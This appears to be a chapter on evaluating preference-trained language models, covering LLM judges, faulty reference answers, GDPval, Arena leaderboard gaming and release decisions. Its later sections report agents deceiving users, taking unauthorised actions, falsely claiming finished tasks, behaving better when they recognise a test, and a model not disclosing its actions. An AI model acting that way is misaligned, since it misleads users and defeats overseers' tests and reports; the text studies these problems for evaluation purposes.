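|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

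People accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the judge accepted only 62.1%. The judge seldom approved a wrong answer, but it rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8/72.0). Some of these rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

Such a strict judge can distort a test of preference alignment. If training makes a model's answers longer, fewer of them will look underspecified, so the score can rise even if no more answers are right. As with any LLM judge, the evaluator can have people mark a sample of each model's answers and use those marks to correct that model's score.

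When a question has only a few good answers, the evaluator can supply several references and accept an answer that matches any of them. For longer answers, it helps to separate the essential points from the wording. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), legal experts marked the passages of each reference that mattered for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. Within each passage, they marked the few words that an answer needed to cover to be correct. The LLM judge then checked the model's answer against these passages. An answer can use a different order or style without losing marks, but it may still lose marks for a sound argument that the experts did not foresee.

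### When the reference is wrong

MT-Bench came with GPT-4 reference answers for its mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers who built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions, checked 40 of these references by hand and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

Suppose 10% of a test's reference answers are wrong. A model that is always right then scores 90%. If the errors in the reference answers are unrelated to the models' answers and no model matches a wrong reference answer, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 72%. The better model still scores higher, but by 9 points instead of 10.

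Keys written by another model can distort comparisons more because two models may make the same mistakes. If the weaker model in this example gives the same wrong answer as every faulty key, its score rises to 72% + 10% = 82%, above the better model's 81%. A model trained on GPT-4's answers could gain a similar advantage on a test that uses GPT-4's answers as references.

The BFF-Bench researchers corrected the faulty references and tested how reference quality affects LLM judges. Six models answered the 160 finance questions and the 40 from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, using human-checked references.

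- Verified references brought every judge closer to the analysts. A small judge with such references could do better than the much larger GPT-4o without them.
- On questions that GPT-4o could not answer correctly, using its own answers as references left its agreement with the analysts only slightly above chance (κ = 0.14).
- Deliberately wrong references made judges reject many right answers. They did more harm than unrelated references or none at all.
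- References by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones if people had confirmed that they were correct.

The last result suggests a cheaper way to build a test, in which a model drafts the answers and specialists check them. But the study probably overstates the benefit of references somewhat, because the analysts had the same references as the judges and were told to treat them as correct even if they noticed an error. That alone would bring their verdicts closer together.

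GPT-4o sometimes detected that a reference was wrong and approved the right answer anyway. Evaluators can find wrong references by asking a specialist to review the questions where strong models' answers contradict the reference. They should check the disagreements of both the starting model and the trained one, because correcting only the references that lowered the trained model's score would bias the test in its favour.

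### When the model is better than the reference

Human-written references can also be mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used the posters' own summaries as references. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences beat these references in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times as large trained only to imitate them won 43%.

The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65% of comparisons with the references after a correction for length, which had accounted for about 5 points. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the highest score, 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references. Any measure of resemblance to the references would have counted the improvements in these summaries as departures.

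The raters could have been wrong, as the contractors who rewarded copying in Ziegler and colleagues' study probably were. Stiennon and colleagues took more care to prevent this by training their raters, giving them regular feedback and monitoring their judgments. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The result is therefore unlikely to have depended on an obvious misunderstanding, but the raters and researchers may still have overlooked the same problems.

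Reference summaries for news articles were also weak. On a standard collection from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. The researchers checked this result and generally agreed with the raters.

A model's win over the reference is weaker evidence of quality when an LLM judge picks the winner. All the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested strongly preferred models' answers to the human-written ones. Yet most of these judges agreed more with people's choices between two models when they also saw the human-written answer. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges liked the style of model-written text and overlooked qualities such as correctness. If so, the human-written answers were still useful for checking content, even though the judges rated them poorly.

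### When the judge rewards resemblance

In one of the prompts they tested, Shi and colleagues told the judge to choose the answer closer to the reference in both meaning and style. With this prompt, the judge matched people's choices 77.7% of the time, almost as often as with their best prompt. Similarity to the reference can therefore be a good substitute for quality when the reference is good and the other answers are mostly worse. It stops working when a model improves on the reference, for example by adding a warning missing from the reference.

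HREF's ranking of 37 models shows how much this can affect a test of preference alignment. The ranking includes Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in versions from before and after DPO training. The table gives the win rates of the 70-billion-parameter versions against the baseline model's answers:

| Kind of task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 23.6% | 42.8% |
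| Brainstorming | 2.8% | 51.3% |
| Summarisation | 4.0% | 27.7% |
| Open questions | 95.1% | 56.9% |
| Numerical data | 60.4% | 25.4% |

Preference training seems to have helped Tülu overall. Its score on open questions fell sharply, but this need not mean that it knew less after training. HREF scored these questions by how close an answer's embedding was to that of the human-written answer. GPT4All-13B, an early and much weaker model, scored 90.2% on them and 9.9% overall, so high scores on open questions probably reflect short answers that sound like the human ones.

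The fall on numerical data is harder to dismiss, because the LLM judge could see the reference when it compared the answers. But several weak early models also beat the trained Tülu on these tasks, so the judge may have favoured brief answers here too. Checking this would require reading the answers.

Preference training can be expected to move a model away from typical human answers. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that people may want an assistant to be more patient and thorough than they would be themselves. The training target with a penalty for drift is

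probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for the answer and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a question briefly 80% of the time and thoroughly 20% of the time, exactly as people do. If the preference for thorough answers makes e^(r/β) four times as large for them, the trained model writes thorough answers

0.2 × 4 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 50%

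of the time. It has become less like the people who wrote the answers because it learned what people prefer.

Yuan and colleagues confirmed this effect with Qwen and Llama models. They first fitted the models to human-written answers and then used DPO on pairs of such answers. The models became better at predicting human preferences but gave lower probability to human answers they had not seen. The probability a model gives to human-written answers is therefore a poor test of preference alignment. When Lyu and colleagues used it to choose between models, it matched the raters only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing.

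### Leaked references and references used in training

If a test's answers enter the training data, a model can score well by memorizing them. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of Arena conversations, contains significant portions of AlpacaEval, a popular test of how well models follow instructions. A developer who trains on those conversations may unknowingly train on parts of AlpacaEval.

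The timing of the leak affects the comparison between the starting and trained models. If the answers leaked before preference alignment, both models' scores are too high, but the difference between them may still be informative. If the answers were in the preference data, only the trained model's score is inflated, and the leak's effect looks like successful training.

Errors in an answer key can help reveal a leak. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that answers independently of the key should rarely score much above 90%, so a score of 97% suggests that it has seen the key or learned from the same faulty source. Another check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has memorised the old test will do noticeably worse on these.

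HREF keeps its main set of 4,258 instructions private. Its judge is an open model that the researchers can run on their own computers, so they never have to send the questions to another company. Developers can practise on a public set of 430 instructions, which gives almost the same model ranking (a correlation of 0.98). However, the model used as the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also topped the ranking. Judges may favour answers in their own style, and keeping the test private does not prevent this.

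Developers also use references deliberately in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already does this with exact keys, and Shi and colleagues extended the idea to requests without a single right answer. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3 and then compare its own new answers, with DeepSeek's answers as references. It learned from these comparisons by DPO. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the results were:

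| Training | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| Imitating DeepSeek-V3 only | 53.9% |
| Then DPO, with ROUGE as the reward | 56.4% |
| Then DPO, with the model as judge and no references | 67.5% |
| Then DPO, with the model as judge and references | 73.1% |

References clearly made the training more effective by this measure. But as with thumbs-up ratings, references the developer used in training no longer provide independent evidence. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on other benchmarks. They still used an LLM to judge the results, so their evidence shares some of the weaknesses of the training signal.

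Testing on held-out questions works better when the references are exact answers than when they are examples of good answers. If a model trained on one set of arithmetic problems also solves new ones, it has learned to get the right results. But a model trained on DeepSeek's essays may write new ones that resemble DeepSeek's because it has learned only the style. Comparing its essays with new references from the same author would reward that style again, so the evaluator needs references from different authors or a different kind of check.

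### A contest with professionals' own work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually thorough direct comparison of model answers with reference answers. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The work took the professionals seven hours on average, and each task went through about five human reviews.

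For 220 of these tasks, other specialists in the same occupation compared the professionals' work with that of seven AI models. The specialists saw the request, the files and the unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour. The researchers collected three products per model for each task and had three specialists judge each one, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products judged as good as or better than the professional's.

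This figure counts each tie as a full success, so two equally good competitors that sometimes tie would each score above 50%. If they tied in 10% of comparisons, for example, each would score 55%. The 95% interval depends on how similarly the nine comparisons for each task turned out. It would be about ±2 points if they were independent and nearly ±7 if they always agreed.

Even after an hour of expert attention, two specialists agreed with each other only 71% of the time, partly because they judged layout and style as well as accuracy. They could also sometimes guess which model had produced a file, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An automatic grader agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

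Later models have overtaken the professionals by this measure. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% in December 2025, and in OpenAI's updated results the best model won or tied roughly 74% of the time. These results apply to tasks that the prompt fully specifies and that a worker can complete without talking to anyone. Models did worse with less context in the original study, and real clients often leave some out. OpenAI has published the requests and files for the 220 tasks, so newer models may have trained on them.

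Recent scores often come from GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that compares models with one another instead of with the professionals. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 9-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. On an earlier version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons.

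Ranking models against one another keeps the test useful once they outperform the professionals, but the scores no longer show how any model compares with a person. To measure the effect of preference alignment, an evaluator could test the starting model and the trained model against the professionals, as in the original contest, and compare their win rates.

### Which references deserve the name

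A reference is a gold standard if competent people working separately arrive at the same answer. Arithmetic results, well-documented dates, figures copied from a supplied contract and records of events, such as an airline's list of bookings, usually qualify. For these tasks, an exact key or a judge who sees the key can show that raters preferred a wrong answer.

An evaluator can check the answer key by asking a second specialist to answer 100 of the questions without seeing it. If the specialist disagrees with the key on 12 of them, a third can investigate those. Suppose 5 of the 12 turn out to be mistakes in the key. Then at least about 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and a 2-point difference between models could depend on them. If a disagreement comes from different but defensible opinions, the question has no gold-standard answer.

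Judging legal and medical explanations often requires both a reference and readers' opinions. Evaluators can use the reference to check whether a deadline is 14 or 30 days, and ask readers whether the explanation is clear.

For summaries, advice and creative writing, a reference is usually one author's attempt. It can still be useful to compare against if the author is good. Before using the references, the evaluator can have specialists compare them blind with the starting model's answers. If the specialists prefer the starting model's answers half the time, moving closer to the references is no evidence that training improved the model.

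## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

Preference comparisons, user reactions and checks against reference answers often favour different models, and this alone doesn't indicate a mistake. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ranked several thousand open models both by their scores on five sets of questions with reference answers and by the scores of reward models that predict helpfulness or honesty. For pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, the two rankings agreed on the better model only 48% to 57% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The study used reward models in place of people, so the result is only rough evidence about human preferences.

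An evaluator who decides which measure counts only after seeing the results can often find one that favours the new model, so it is better to decide beforehand.

### Deciding before the results arrive

1. Write down the claim, and for each measure the result that would support it. Allow for a third outcome, "inconclusive", when the confidence interval includes both good and bad values.
2. Name the measures that can block a release on their own. If a model deletes files without permission, no win rate should make up for it.
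3. Set aside one set of prompts and one panel of raters for a single final test. Use other prompts and raters during development.
4. Run every measure on the same version of the model and, where possible, on the same prompts. If specialists see only hard factual questions while other raters see everything, a difference between the panels may come from the prompts.
5. Read the results together and report all of them, along with the number of versions tested on the way.

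Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an equally good old one on five independent measures and declares success if any measure shows a significant win. Each measure has a 2.5% chance of favouring the new model by luck, so the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. Requiring a win on every measure makes it easier to miss a real improvement. If the new model is better on three independent measures and each has 90% power, it will pass all three only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time.

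Averaging the measures into one score hides the disagreement. If a model wins 64% of comparisons with one panel and 49% with another, the average is 56.5%, which doesn't match either panel's result.

### A worked release

Suppose a developer wants to replace a model that gives practical and factual advice. Three panels compare the old and new models' answers on random samples from the same final set of prompts, with one judgment per prompt. Only specialists see a verified reference answer beside each pair. Both models also answer 1,000 questions that have an answer key.

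| Measure | Threshold written beforehand | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raters (1,000 judgments) | Whole interval above 50% | 64 ± 3% | Met |
| Fresh raters (1,000 judgments) | Whole interval above 50% | 57 ± 3% | Met |
| Specialists with references (600 judgments) | Better: whole interval above 50%. No worse: whole interval above 47% | 49 ± 4% | Inconclusive |
| Accuracy on keyed questions | Better: whole interval above zero change. No worse: loss of less than 2 points | 71% before, 70% after | Inconclusive |
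| Thumbs up as a share of clicks | None; used only to guide further checks | 75% before, 82% after | No verdict |

The results support the claims that the model fits its training raters and that other people prefer it, as far as those people resemble the fresh raters. They don't support the claim that its answers are in fact better.

The preference margin fell from 14 points with the training raters to 7 with the fresh ones. This 7-point drop has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real, and some of the 64% reflects tastes specific to the training team. An evaluator who had only the training raters' result would have overstated the model's appeal to other people.

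The specialists' win rate is 8 ± 5 points below the fresh raters'. Careless specialists could produce such a gap, because random mistakes move a win rate towards 50%. But to lower a true win rate of 57% to even 53%, the top of the specialists' interval, they would have to misjudge about 29% of pairs. Two specialists would then agree on only 59% of pairs. The evaluator can check their agreement by having some specialists judge the same pairs.

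The specialist test was too small to show that the new model is no worse. Even if the models were equally good, a test with 600 judgments would meet the 47% threshold only about three times in ten. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 2,900 judgments.

Suppose both models are right on 640 of the keyed questions, only the old model on 70, and only the new model on 60. The change in accuracy is then −1 ± 2.2 points, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a small gain.

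The rise in thumbs up settles nothing, since a warmer tone alone could have caused it.

Several explanations fit all five results:

- The new answers are about as accurate as the old ones and easier to read. Fresh raters valued the clearer writing, while specialists concentrated on the facts.
- The new model's wrong answers are more convincing, so people accept more of them.
- Gains and losses cancel out. The specialists may prefer the new model 55% of the time on half the prompts and 43% on the other half.
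- The references favour the old model, perhaps because an earlier version drafted them or because specialists marked down correct additions.

Breaking down the specialists' result by topic would test the third explanation, and having another specialist review a sample of the references would test the fourth. Which of the first two explanations is correct matters most for the release, and measuring the false approval rate would settle that.

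The keyed questions already supply most of the material, because each model got 230 of them wrong. The evaluator shows fresh raters one answer at a time, without the key, and asks whether they would accept it as right. The raters also need to see a similar number of right answers, or they may learn to reject everything. With this many wrong answers, the difference between the models' false approval rates has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

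Suppose raters accept 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new model's. If these rates hold for all wrong answers, people would believe 116 of the old model's 290 wrong answers per 1,000 (290 × 0.40) and 180 of the new model's 300 (300 × 0.60). The developer should keep the old model, even though people prefer the new one. If the rates were instead 40% and 41%, people would believe 116 and 123 wrong answers. The developer could then reasonably release the new model as easier to read, without claiming that it is more accurate.

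### Other patterns

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training raters prefer the new model; fresh raters have no preference | The model learned one team's habits, or the panels had different instructions | Both panels judge the same pairs under the same instructions |
| Specialists prefer it and accuracy rises; fresh raters have no preference | The improvement is hard for lay readers to see, or plainer writing offsets it | Show raters the verified errors and have them choose again |
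| All panels prefer it; users complain more | The test prompts no longer resemble real requests, or the product is slower or refuses more | Read the complaints and redraw the prompts from recent logs |
| Raters prefer it; keyed accuracy drops sharply | Training damaged a skill, or answers no longer have the format the program expects | Mark 100 of the "wrong" answers by hand |
| It wins overall but loses in one category | The test contains few prompts of that kind | Report each category and weight it by actual use |
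| Every measure improves; new questions of the same kind show no gain | Test material leaked into training, or the developer chose the version that did best on the old test | Run a fresh test and count how many versions took the old one |

Overall win rates often hide differences between categories. Jung and colleagues found that models' ranks on the public Arena website varied with the type of prompt, and that about 30% of the prompts in their data concerned software and AI development. A model that writes good code therefore has an advantage there, but a customer who wants travel advice may never notice it.

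### What happens when a test is reused

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all exactly as good as the old one, and compares each with it on 500 judgments. Each win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√500, or 2.24 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so the best-scoring version will win about 53.4% of its comparisons, even though its true win rate is 50%. The chance that at least one version will appear better than the old model by a statistically significant margin is 22%.

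The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of judgments:

| Equal versions tested | 100 judgments each | 500 judgments each | 3,000 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.1 points |

Testing the chosen version again on new prompts with new raters removes this luck, since its expected win rate goes back to 50%. This is the reason to save one set of prompts and raters until the end. If the model fails the final test and the developer changes it, the next verdict requires new prompts and new raters.

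### The dispute over Arena's leaderboard

Companies can do the same thing on a public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million Arena comparisons and reported that some companies had tested many versions of a model under anonymous names. Arena published a score only for the version that a company released. The researchers counted 27 anonymous versions from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

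The team submitted the same model twice to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 52% of the time. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish can still get a higher rank by publishing the higher one.

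The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes.

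The arithmetic above makes Arena's figure plausible. A gain of 2.1 percentage points in win rate is about 14 points on Arena's scale. But a company that tested 27 equally good versions with only 1,000 votes each could expect to gain about 22 points from luck.

Larger gains are possible if the versions really differ, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair defence if votes reflect quality. But if voters also reward flattery or confident errors, choosing among 27 versions by vote also selects for those faults, and collecting new votes corrects only for luck.

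For example, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies could benefit from training on the conversations they received through Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rise as much on the leaderboard itself. It does show that training on similar material can raise one score substantially without a comparable gain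 elsewhere.

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The new votes reduce the effect of a lucky score during testing. The policy of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. It doesn't require publication of the scores of unreleased versions, so readers cannot tell how many versions a company tried before one ranked highly. Publishing these scores was the first change Singh and colleagues had asked for, and Willison had criticised Arena's initial reply for avoiding the point.

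### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a final test that is run only once can miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could therefore still fail about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

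Preference comparisons are even less sensitive. If a model gives dangerous advice in 0.3% of its answers and raters reject all of those answers, the win rate falls by at most 0.3 points, which is too small a drop for a panel of ordinary size to detect.

Evaluators can do better by concentrating on situations where they expect failures. Suppose a failure happens only when users mention a medical emergency, and such messages make up 2% of conversations. A thousand emergency trials without a failure limit the failure rate in emergencies to 0.3%, and therefore the rate for all conversations to 0.3% × 2%, or 0.006%. The weakness of this method is that evaluators have to know which situations to test.

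*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models this way, with 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and scheming. If the scenarios are evenly divided, each behaviour has about 24 scenarios. A model that passed each of those once could still fail in up to 12% of similar situations, so a set of this size is better for finding common faults than for ruling out rare ones.

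### Long tasks with tools

Many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites. A rater who compares two finished reports doesn't see the steps that produced them. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, a task with 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one.

The finished work can also fail to show what the agent did. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, has so far listed 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. The catalogue shows that these failures occur but not how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

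To estimate how often an agent misbehaves, an evaluator has to examine complete records of its work, including records of tasks that seem successful. The post *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an LLM judge that reads such records and flags each kind of misbehaviour. A case counts as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences, such as destructive changes that are hard to reverse.

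Arena began ranking agents in June 2026, using signals from real sessions such as repeated attempts and users' corrections. One signal originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, which gave no credit to models that made fewer mistakes. In September, Arena changed the calculation to include every turn it could judge. In October, it added an index of more serious problems, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

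### Models that behave differently in tests

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A capable model may notice signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy set of files. If it then behaves more carefully, the test underestimates how often it will misbehave. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule in 2% of all other tasks, including real ones. The evaluator will see a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use.

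New prompts don't solve this, because the model only has to recognise the kind of situation, not the particular question. A larger sample doesn't help either.

An evaluator can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same tasks with and without an explicit hint that they are a test. If the hint changes the model's behaviour, the ordinary results are suspect, but a model that behaves the same way may have recognised the test without the hint. Tasks rebuilt from real requests are harder to recognise as tests. A limited release lets the evaluator compare behaviour in tests and in real sessions, but for dangerous actions the evaluator needs to know whether they differ before any release.

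### A release decided on other evidence

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a release because of behaviour that could easily have gone undetected in users' ratings. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

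The model had also improved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Users would probably have noticed and liked this, and those who believed an inaccurate account of the work might have rated the model even higher. A preference comparison could therefore have favoured the release.

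These news accounts give no failure rates or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set its standard in advance. The tests may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems, and it had paused some training the week before.

The decision still differs from the one OpenAI made about the GPT-4o update in 2025, when it let users' positive reactions outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI later explained that, at the time, it used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch directly. With GPT-6.1 Astra, evidence of deception helped stop a launch.
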